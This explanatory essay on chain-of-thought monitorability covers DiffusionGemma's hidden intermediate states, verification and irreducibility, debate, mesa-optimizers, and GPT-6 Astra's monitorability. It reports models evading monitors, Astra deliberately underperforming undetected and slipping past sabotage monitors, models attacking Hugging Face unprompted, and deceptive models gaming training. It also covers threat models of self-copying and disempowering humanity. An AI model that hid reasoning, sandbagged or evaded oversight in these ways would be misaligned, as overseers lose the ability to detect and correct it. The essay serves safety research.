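Whether DiffusionGemma hides much more reasoning than an ordinary model depends on whether people can read these vectors. If they can't, a hidden path can run through all 48 steps, and the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they can, the longest hidden path covers only one step, and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The 608,016 figure assumes the maximum number of steps, and would be about a third as large with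 the typical number.

Engels and colleagues tested which figure is more appropriate by limiting the information in the vectors. At every step and position, they kept only the most probable tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. They kept the top eight tokens in one version and every token with a probability above 0.03, at most 33 tokens, in the other. For example, if a position's leading probabilities were 0.62, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02, they would keep only the first three in the second version.

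Under either limit, the model did as well as before on benchmarks of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science, so it evidently doesn't need most of the information the vectors could carry. The test is still less strict than reading one word per position, because the remaining tokens keep their exact probabilities, and a model could in principle encode information in them. Average scores could also hide problems on which the limits hurt performance, and Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as future work.

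A short list of tokens could still be a private code, so the researchers also checked what the tokens were. They ran the model on 800 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, for all 48 steps, and compared the tokens at each step with the finished text. A token counted as explained in any of these cases:

- It was the final token at that position.
- It was a final token within ten positions on either side.
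- It was close in meaning to one of those tokens, which meant being among its 50 nearest neighbours in a Gemma model's vector space.

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the first steps. Most of the information passed between steps therefore seems to be guesses about the words the model will write.

The top-eight version looked less reassuring because, in later steps, many of its tokens matched nothing in the finished text. By then the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one token, so the other seven were probably noise, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden reasoning in such tokens. The threshold version is more convincing because it discards tokens to which the model gives very low probability, and the benchmarks show that the model doesn't need them.

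### Text that doesn't form in order

Understanding DiffusionGemma requires knowing how it gets from one snapshot to the next, as well as reading each snapshot. Engels and colleagues tried to work this out too, and found behaviour that an ordinary language model can't show because it writes from left to right.

The model estimates the length of its answer before the words are final. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it marked every position after the 55th as empty, with near certainty, after one step. The final answer had 50 tokens. The researchers could calculate an expected length at each step by adding up each position's probability of not being empty.

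It can also correct an answer after writing out its reasoning. One prompt asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning second. At the fourth step, the model's leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in its reasoning, then changed the answer to 8, which is right (21² = 441 up to 28² = 784). The intermediate steps show that at least some of the reasoning came before the final answer, whereas someone who saw only the finished text might suspect that the model had made up the explanation afterwards. In other cases the model kept an early wrong answer.

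When writing code, the model often starts with the overall structure and the main loop, then fills in the variables and comments that appear above them. The order in which words settle is a clue to how the model assembled its answer, but it doesn't prove that one word led to another.

Earlier in the square-numbers example, the model gave probability to both a one-digit and a two-digit answer. A two-digit answer takes up one more position, so it would shift every later word along by one. At the third step, the probabilities were a roughly equal mixture of the two versions of the sentence. Engels and colleagues call this "sequence smearing".

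Smearing shows why readable snapshots may not reveal the algorithm. Suppose "north" and "south" are equally likely at one position, and "gate" and "bridge" are equally likely at the next. The model's candidates might be "north gate" and "south bridge", or "north bridge" and "south gate". Both cases give the same probabilities at each position, because those probabilities don't record which words belong together. With ten such positions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sentences, and a person could understand every token in the snapshot without knowing which of those sentences were the model's candidates.

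So far the evidence shows smearing only over spacing. The researchers looked for cases where the model held two sentences with quite different meanings, but found no convincing ones.

In the most worrying example for a monitor, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, like the Fibonacci numbers, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 would become "1Gold", but the next term would still depend on 13. DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the task by writing the 3, using it to work out later terms, and then replacing it, so a digit the calculation needed is missing from the finished text.

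In this case the researchers could reconstruct what happened from the snapshots, because the task was short and they knew which digit to look for. They have no general method for describing the algorithm behind an arbitrary canvas, and they list automating this as an open problem.

### Monitoring the finished text

DiffusionGemma's good result on OpenAI's public evaluations, where monitors saw only the finished text, comes from six of the 12 evaluations. The researchers had to leave out the outcome-property test, as well as five others in which at least one of the models responded too little to the change in its input.

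The responses also ran over many canvases. Words can form in any order within a canvas, but each finished canvas becomes fixed text for the next one, so a long response still passes through readable text every 256 tokens. Engels and colleagues think this may partly explain the result. A test with all the reasoning on one canvas would be more informative about diffusion itself, and such a test will matter more if future models use larger canvases.

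Showing the monitor the intermediate steps could help with cases such as the vanishing 3, but the monitor would have to read much more. One canvas has 256 positions, so 48 steps would give 256 × 48 = 12,288 position snapshots, each with one or more candidate tokens. Even if generation stopped after a typical number of steps, the monitor would have to check at least 12 times as many positions as in the finished text.

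### Whether vector states will stay readable

Engels and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to other models. DiffusionGemma's vectors are averages of token vectors by construction, which makes them more likely to have meanings that people can recognise, whereas COCONUT's vectors aren't constrained this way. Even in diffusion models, much larger canvases or heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only results could make the intermediate states harder to read. They also concede that their case for treating the states as readable isn't conclusive, since calling a translated vector "interpretable" could lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for harmless text.

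Redwood Research doesn't count DiffusionGemma's vectors as readable. It considers this kind of interpretability work worthwhile, but doubts it will fully replace a readable chain of thought and predicts it will become less effective as models grow. Under Redwood Research's rule, diffusion models that pass on only tokens are readable, but it expects their reasoning to be less legible than an ordinary chain of thought, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning.

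The two groups disagree mainly about what to assume before anyone has examined a model, and less about DiffusionGemma itself. Redwood Research's rule has to work before training, while Engels and colleagues could test a finished model. Their result shows that vectors can be largely readable in a model of this size, but it isn't evidence about larger models. No one has yet directly tested Redwood Research's prediction that the methods will weaken with scale. Running the same restriction test on models of different sizes, before and after reinforcement learning, would do so.

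Engels and colleagues hope that if simple methods such as the logit lens stop working, newer tools will translate vectors into ordinary sentences. One of these is the natural language autoencoder, which describes a vector in text and then tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Redwood Research sees a danger in building such a translator into the model, so that each step passes its vector on as text. If the text is long enough to rebuild the vector almost perfectly, the system works just like one that passes on the vector. Training for accurate rebuilding could also turn the words into an arbitrary code that still looks like English. A translator outside the model avoids the first problem, but its users would still need to check that its descriptions are true, for example by changing a vector and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

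It's uncertain how soon leading models will depend on such tools. Engels and colleagues write that developers have a reason to switch to vectors, because text discards a great deal of information between steps. But they add that models learn to reason in language so well during pre-training that moving them away from it may take a lot of further training.

Redwood Research reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has a chain of thought that is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. It says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater hidden depth being a significant factor. Outsiders can't check this explanation because OpenAI hasn't published the model's architecture. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with an NLS depth above 17,000.

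## Why clear steps may not make the whole clear

Researchers studying DiffusionGemma could read nearly every token it passed between steps, but they had no general method for working out how one draft led to the next. The same difficulty arises outside neural networks. We can know a system's rule exactly, read every intermediate state and still be unable to predict what it will eventually do.

### Rule 110

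Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all update at the same time. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries defines the rule.

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

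A 0 becomes 1 if the value to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. If we start from a single 1 with zeros everywhere else, the row grows to the left: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001.

Rule 110 is simpler than any layer of a neural network, but it can carry out any computation that a computer can. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for translating any Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row. The row has a central section and repeating patterns that continue forever on both sides. As Rule 110 runs, the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine halts.

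Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will ever halt. So no general procedure can decide whether those 14 digits will ever appear under Rule 110, even though a child could check any single update.

The proof assumes an infinite row of cells. A ring of 100 cells has only 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states, so it must eventually repeat, and one could answer any question about its behavior by simulating it for long enough. In practice, nobody could run the simulation for that long.

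Some questions about Rule 110 are easy, though. Suppose the row has a rightmost 1. Its right neighbour is 0, so it stays 1. Every cell further to the right is a 0 with another 0 on its right, so it stays 0. The rightmost 1 therefore never moves. We can prove this invariant without simulating anything.

### What computational irreducibility claims

The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that many systems of this kind are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find the state after n steps is to work through all n.

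Some simple rules have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, each cell's new value is the XOR of its two neighbours. If the first row contains a single 1, the row after 1,024 steps contains just two 1s, each 1,024 cells from the starting point. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, note that a program can write down the nth row directly in time proportional to n, while simulating every row takes time proportional to n².

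They also found that "working through every step" is hard to define. A program could compute slightly altered versions of the states and convert only the last one back, which avoids the original states but saves no work. Under their definition, a system is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state for all n must also produce, in order, data from which each earlier state can be computed quickly. They proved that no program can compute the nth state of such a system substantially faster than an efficient simulation.

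But Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any particular system meets this definition, listing only candidates, including Rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call Rule 110 the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible, because it can carry out any computation. That property rules out a general method for predicting what will eventually happen, but it doesn't prove that there is no shortcut to the millionth row from a given start.

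There is indirect evidence against large shortcuts. Cook reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. So if shallow circuits of reasonable size could predict Rule 110, they could also solve every problem that computers solve efficiently, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Predicting less than everything

Even an irreducible system may be predictable in the respects that matter. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a rule the blocks followed.

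Their clearest example is Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. They divided its row into blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. After every three steps, a block is 1 only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 1 three steps earlier. For example, a run of nine 1s shrinks to three. Someone interested only in large runs of 1s can therefore predict their decay without tracking the rest of the pattern.

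Israeli and Goldenfeld found such simplifications for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but not all of them are useful. One for Rule 110 relies on the rule never producing the sequence 01010. It tracks only blocks with that pattern, which all vanish after the start, so it reveals almost nothing about the computation. Finding simplifications also requires a search, and *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) replaced the original brute-force search with one that abandons unpromising candidates early.

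Similarly, an analyst of an iterated model need not predict every number in the state to show that a controller never exceeds a speed limit. The difficulty depends on the property as well as the step, and a property that is simple to state can be as easy to analyze as the rightmost 1 or as hard as the halting problem.

### Verifying one pass and verifying a loop

Formal verification checks whether any input in a stated range can produce a forbidden output. For a feedforward network, which runs once from input to output, this takes a lot of computation in the worst case. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) cites a proof that the problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations when linear inequalities describe both the input range and the forbidden outputs.

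The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which can be on or off. Once we fix which are on, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. But 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. This is a worst-case result, as with the explanation questions that Barceló and colleagues studied, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

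To verify a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, we can unroll it into a feedforward network with one copy of the original for each step. If the number of steps is unlimited, no general procedure can verify every network. Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine by storing the machine's memory in the digits of its internal values. A procedure that could verify every such network would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

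Their proof assumes exact numbers with unlimited digits. Real networks round their numbers and so have finitely many states, which makes the question decidable in principle. This helps little in practice, because a state of only 16 numbers with 32 bits each has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible values.

### An invariant for a recurrent network

The halting problem rules out a method that works for every network, but a proof for a particular network may still be short. Jacoby and colleagues give an example with one memory value, m, which starts at 0. At each step the network reads an input x between −3 and 3 and computes

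v = ReLU(m + x)

It outputs v and stores it as the new m. Can the output reach 16 within five steps?

Unrolling would require checking five copies of the network together. The alternative is to prove that m ≤ 3(t − 1) at the start of every step t:

- At step 1, m is 0 and 3(1 − 1) is also 0, so the statement holds.
- If it holds at step t, then v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the limit the statement sets for step t + 1.

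The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15. The same two checks prove the bound for every later step, although the bound keeps rising. If the network instead halved its memory before adding the input, m ≤ 6 would be an invariant, since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. The output could never exceed 6, however long the network ran.

Jacoby and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such bounds. For a single memory value, it picks a rate of growth for the bound and uses a verifier for feedforward networks to check whether the bound still holds after one step. The program loosens the bound if it fails, and tightens it if it holds but is too loose to rule out the forbidden output. The search is harder with several memory values, because loosening the bound on one can invalidate the bound on another.

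They tested the program on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 units each, checking whether changing each input number by at most 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. The program proved this impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), with a median time of about five seconds. The rest were inconclusive, since a failed proof could mean either that the network was vulnerable or that the proof needed a better invariant. On a smaller network running for 180 steps, the program finished in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling hadn't finished after 24 hours.

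An iterated model uses the same weights at every step, so proving that one step preserves the bound covers all of them. An untied network would need a separate proof for each layer.

But the program succeeded less often as the number of steps grew, because its bounds rose steadily while the real values usually didn't. Each check also covered a limited number of steps, at most 20 in the main test. The networks had only a few memory values in each recurrent layer. The property was also easy to write as an inequality, but nobody knows how to write "the model isn't deceiving its user" as one.

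### What a single part can reveal

An invariant describes the whole state, but researchers often inspect a single part of a network, such as one attention head or weight matrix, and try to infer what the network does. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu et al., 2023) studies when this inference fails.

The task was to continue strings of matching brackets of several types. The string "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not, because its brackets close in the wrong order. The textbook method keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closes the most recent one first. An analyst might therefore expect attention to focus on the last bracket still open.

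Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do the task perfectly while attending equally to every earlier position. Its vectors for a bracket and its partner cancel out, so only the brackets that are still open contribute to the average over the whole string, and the MLP can compute which of them comes last. The attention pattern is the same for every task that a model solves with uniform attention, so we can't learn anything about brackets from it.

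They then proved a more general theorem about weight matrices. It concerns a large transformer with random weights, which is pruned by setting some of the weights to zero. If the large transformer is wide enough and has four times as many layers as a given smaller transformer, then with high probability some pruning of it closely approximates the smaller one. For any single weight matrix in the large transformer, two prunings can be identical in that matrix and still approximate transformers that do completely different things, so someone who looked only at that matrix couldn't tell them apart.

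The theorem assumes random starting weights, limits on the size of the target's weights and a slightly modified architecture. It proves that such pairs of networks exist, but doesn't estimate how often training produces them. Experiments by Wen and colleagues are more informative about that. The small transformers they trained predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of the models' attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. On one test string, patterns from different random starts differed by an average of 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

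None of this rules out reverse-engineering. Wen and colleagues note that their results don't contradict work that traces whole circuits, such as the work on the Sokoban network. Reading one rule is enough to understand the parity loop because no other parts can change that rule's effect. But in a looped transformer, each matrix still works together with all the others.

### Dividing a task into parts people can check

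The steps of Rule 110 have no meaning beyond the rule itself, but when people divide up a task, they can choose parts that each have a purpose someone else can check.

Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions, each of which a person or AI system can answer without seeing the rest. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied it as a way to supervise AI systems. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a method for building such systems out of many separate calls to a language model:

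1. Run the system on a set of examples and find one with a wrong answer.
2. Read the record of all the calls and identify the part that failed.
3. Improve that part, for instance by splitting it into smaller questions or giving it more context.
4. Run the system again and repeat.

Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% with a less divided system to 65%. On two other tasks it rose from 53% to 70% and from 38% to 69%. Readable parts helped the developers find and fix mistakes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division, because the developers also improved individual parts in other ways. The method also depends on someone recognising a wrong answer.

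*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether answering the parts of a question separately makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, which the model could split into questions about his breed, that breed's size and the size of a pouch.

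The study compared an ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered the smaller questions in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each smaller question in a separate context that didn't contain the original question, then used those answers to give a final one.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Smaller questions, one context | Smaller questions, separate contexts |
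|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer's sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answer's sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt favoured a particular answer | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The model answered 79.7% of the questions correctly when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning. Using separate contexts therefore kept about a third of the accuracy gain from a chain of thought. On primary-school science questions, the model scored 85.7% with separate contexts and 88.0% when it answered directly.

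Comparing the two decompositions helps identify what caused each improvement. Most of the increase in sensitivity to inserted mistakes came from the question-and-answer format alone. But biased prompts reduced accuracy even more with that format than with an ordinary chain of thought. Only separate contexts made the drop smaller, presumably because the bias can't affect a call that doesn't include it.

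Some bias can still affect the final answer when a model splits a question into smaller ones. The original question can influence which smaller questions the model generates, and the model can leave out results that conflict with a biased answer. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the smaller questions were the right ones, as well as whether each was answered correctly.

### How errors add up

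Dividing a task into steps creates more places for mistakes. If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable and their errors are independent, all of them will be right only about 37% of the time. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each step would need to be about 99.99% reliable.

Checking and redundancy can change this considerably. The table assumes that the checks introduce no new errors and that two wrong attempts at a step always agree.

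| Procedure | Error rate per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1% | 37% |
| A check that finds and corrects 90% of errors | 0.1% | 90% |
| Majority vote among three independent attempts | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority vote when all three attempts share half of their errors | 0.5% | 60% |

A vote among three independent attempts goes wrong only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The last row is probably closer to what happens when the same language model is run three times, because its attempts tend to share the same misconceptions. A different kind of check, such as running code or measuring something, may help more than further votes.

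A wrong step doesn't always produce a wrong answer. In the parity loop, a second error cancels the first. With the same 1% error rate, the final bit is right about 57% of the time after 100 steps, even though all 100 steps are right only 37% of the time. Written reasoning can also reach the right answer after an error, if the model detects a contradiction or doesn't use the faulty line.

Recovery and faithfulness can conflict, though. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that inserted mistakes changed the final answer more often with factored decomposition, and they count this in its favour. The answer depends more on the visible reasoning, which makes that reasoning more informative, but a real mistake in one part is also more likely to reach the answer.

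### When nobody can find the faulty step

These remedies work only if someone can tell which steps are wrong. In AI debate, a proposed way to supervise capable systems, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small claim, which the judge checks without having to follow the whole argument.

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not be able to find the faulty step either.

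Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater argues that no number in the lower half of the range of possible factors divides it, and that no number in the upper half does either. If both claims are true, the number is prime. The honest debater must now say which half contains a factor, then which quarter, and so on for about 1,000 rounds, until one candidate is left and the judge checks it by division.

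Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. An honest debater could therefore be certain that the number isn't prime but still have to guess, at each step, which half of the remaining candidates contains a factor. The guesses would almost certainly end at a candidate that doesn't divide the number, and the judge would side with the dishonest debater. Here the honest debater could explain the fast test instead, but many questions may have no such alternative argument.

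The judge can't reject all long arguments, because the same argument about a number that really is prime would be correct at every step. Asking how convincing each step is doesn't help either. If one unknown step out of 100 is false, each step alone is 99% likely to be true, even if the conclusion is certainly false.

### The reply from prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to assess.

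If one step of a 100-step argument is false, an estimator that can't find it can give every step a probability of 99%. A prover that also doesn't know where the error is can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong, so the estimates stand, and together they don't support the conclusion. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, whereas in the earlier kind of debate it might have had to solve an intractable problem.

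The most important assumption is stability, which means that a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of 100 necessary steps isn't stable. Even if every step is true, a dishonest estimator can give each one 99% instead of 100%. If we treat the steps as independent, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. Each estimate is so close to right that the prover would struggle to challenge it. An argument supported by several independent lines of evidence can be much more stable, for the same reason that voting reduces errors.

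The proof also assumes that the judge decides the final simple claims reliably and that training produces debaters that play close to optimally. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how many of the questions people would want to ask an advanced AI system have stable arguments.

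## Choosing between the designs for safety

Debate and factored cognition help people check a system that already exists. Developers can also build systems that are easier to check. The balance between many simple steps and a few complex ones affects which methods a model is likely to learn and how much of its reasoning nobody can read.

### Search and stored answers

Suppose a navigation program has to give the next turn for any journey between 1,000 towns. It could store an answer for every pair of start and destination, which takes 999,000 entries, and look one up in a single step. Or it could store a map with a few thousand roads and search it by repeating one rule, which adds the neighbours of every town reached, until it gets to the destination. The search has a much shorter description but takes longer to run.

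*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training involves a similar trade-off. It defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. Training tends to favour models with short descriptions, and a search procedure can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Limits on running time discourage search, because a model with little time to search does better with answers or rules of thumb worked out during training.

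The balance also depends on how varied the task is. Let P be the total amount of selection that training can apply, in bits, and N the number of different situations the model must handle. Training can spend x bits on a search procedure, which then contributes f(x) bits in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations. The best x is the one that maximises

(P − x)/N + f(x)

Suppose P = 1,000 bits, and a working search procedure takes up 200 of them and contributes 5 bits per situation. With 10 situations, storing answers alone provides 1,000/10 = 100 bits per situation, while adding search provides 800/10 + 5 = 85. With 1,000 situations, storing answers alone provides 1 bit per situation, while adding search provides 0.8 + 5 = 5.8. The two are equal at 40 situations.

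A search can pursue the wrong objective skilfully in situations that training never covered, whereas a table with a wrong entry fails only when someone looks up that entry. Researchers worry most about a deceptive model, which has an objective its developers didn't intend and performs well in training so that they won't change that objective.

Repetition doesn't imply search, though. The parity loop repeats a rule but has no objective and compares no alternatives. Of the networks researchers have reverse-engineered, the Sokoban planner comes closest to learned search. Looped language models show a weaker pattern in the same direction. Reusing layers helped them with reasoning exercises but hurt their memory for facts, as we would expect if shared weights favour procedures over stored answers.

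If training does produce a search, its rule and objective may be easier to describe than a huge set of stored responses. But knowing the rule doesn't reveal which plan the search will find in a new situation, and that may be what a safety team most needs to know.

### Small circuits and fast programs

If a preference for short descriptions favours models that search, developers might hope to avoid deceptive models by preferring less computation instead. Circuit size is a precise way to measure that computation. A circuit has no loops, so applying one rule 1,000 times takes 1,000 copies of the rule's gates. The smallest circuit for a task therefore does the least total computation, and it may be very different from the shortest program.

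Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a part with goals of its own. There is an intuitive argument that it couldn't. A deceptive part has to work out that doing the task serves its goals, and then do the task. A circuit that skipped the first stage would be smaller and give the same outputs. But the two stages may not be separable. If the part uses the same planning for the task as for its own goals, the circuit can't do the task once that planning is removed.

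In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that for some tasks the smallest circuit probably would be deceptive. If a task is varied enough, the smallest circuit may be one that searches for a good policy while running, much as developers do when they train a model. That search could find a deceptive policy for the same reasons that ordinary training could. Hubinger assumed that such searches find deceptive policies, so the argument undermines any general guarantee that minimal circuits aren't deceptive, but it doesn't show how common deception would be.

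A related idea is to favour programs that run quickly. Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) gives each program a weight that falls with both its length and its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight. A model that keeps working out whether to cooperate should take longer than one that simply does the task. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) lists this extra reasoning as one reason to doubt that training will produce deceptive models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If the extra reasoning added 1% to the running time, the speed prior would cut the program's weight by only about 1%, and making the program one bit shorter would more than compensate.

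Ordinary training doesn't apply this penalty. A forward pass takes the same time whatever the layers compute, so a model gains nothing by using them less. Developers can penalise long chains of thought, but that discourages the reasoning people can read and rewards a model for moving work into its layers.

So these arguments give developers little reason to expect that using fewer steps will rule out deception. Developers have more direct control over how much serial computation goes unread, because that depends on the architecture they choose.

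### Plans that need many steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that severe harms probably require long planning, which a transformer has to write down. Redwood Research builds on this argument in its case for limiting hidden depth. Its examples include a model setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside its developer's company, performing well in training in order to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but eventually it may have to develop one, find its flaws and revise it.

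Redwood Research accepts that a model with great hidden depth might still write down its intentions, but expects such a model to stop doing so much more easily. Training often rewards outputs that look harmless, which can also make the reasoning text look harmless. This is more dangerous when the model can do the same reasoning without the text.

Investigators have already relied on models' chains of thought. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. According to Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network, reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*).

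### How quickly hidden depth grows

Ordinary transformers get deeper only slowly as they get bigger. Across open models, Redwood Research finds that NLS depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, those that a model uses for each token. According to a well-known rule for efficient training, the number of active parameters should grow with the square root of training computation. Together these give

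NLS depth ∝ (training computation)^(1/8)

Redwood Research uses an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that training computation for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. The table shows how many years of this growth would equal the change in depth from a change of design.

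| Change to an ordinary transformer | Hidden depth multiplied by | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Run all the layers twice before each token | 2 | about 3.4 years |
| Run all the layers eight times before each token | 8 | about 10 years |
| Take 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 | about 34 years |

The trend is based on open models, and Redwood Research thinks developers may find it efficient to increase depth somewhat faster. But even if depth grew much faster, the change would be slow compared with a switch to latent reasoning.

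A limit on NLS depth doesn't prevent developers from training a model to work without its written steps, as Deng and colleagues did. Redwood Research notes that this training doesn't raise the model's NLS depth. Two models of equal NLS depth can therefore differ greatly in how much they can do without writing anything down.

### Tasks without a chain of thought

Researchers can also test that ability directly. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a task leading models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time a person would need.

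Redwood Research supports such tests but sees several difficulties. A model may not use its full ability when it has to answer immediately, or it may deliberately do badly. Training it on similar problems would reveal more of its ability but could also teach it new abilities. Unlike a depth calculation, the test also needs a finished model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran this kind of test on GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary, reports a time horizon of about 30 minutes on maths problems. Its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability. AISI had little time for testing and warned that the figure may be too high, because Astra's training data may have included some of the problems. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

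A model can do a task that takes a person thirty minutes without a long hidden calculation, because it may remember a useful theorem or try several approaches in parallel rather than take many steps in sequence. For a safety team, a long time horizon is still a warning that the model can do substantial work without writing out its reasoning.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that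 even without such an instruction, Astra could write disproportionately less when told that a monitor was present.

The increase in control weakens some reassuring evidence from OpenAI's earlier study, in which reasoning models rarely followed instructions about their chains of thought and control fell with more reinforcement learning. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports success rates of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, the first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, says that Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning.

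OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. It also found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference, arguing that a model could write out the harmless parts of a long plan and work out the incriminating parts internally. Someone planning a revolution could similarly use a notebook that the secret police read, as long as it contained only things like train times.

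Monitors that also see a model's actions depend less on its reasoning text. Korbak says they still work reliably on Astra. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting that Astra scores significantly lower than Sol for most output lengths when monitors see the full context. Both statements can be true if these monitors still catch most misbehaviour but miss more of it than they did with Sol.

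### Capability or architecture

OpenAI and its critics disagree about the cause. Kahn reports that OpenAI used looped layers in part of Astra, a story the technology publication The Information broke. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

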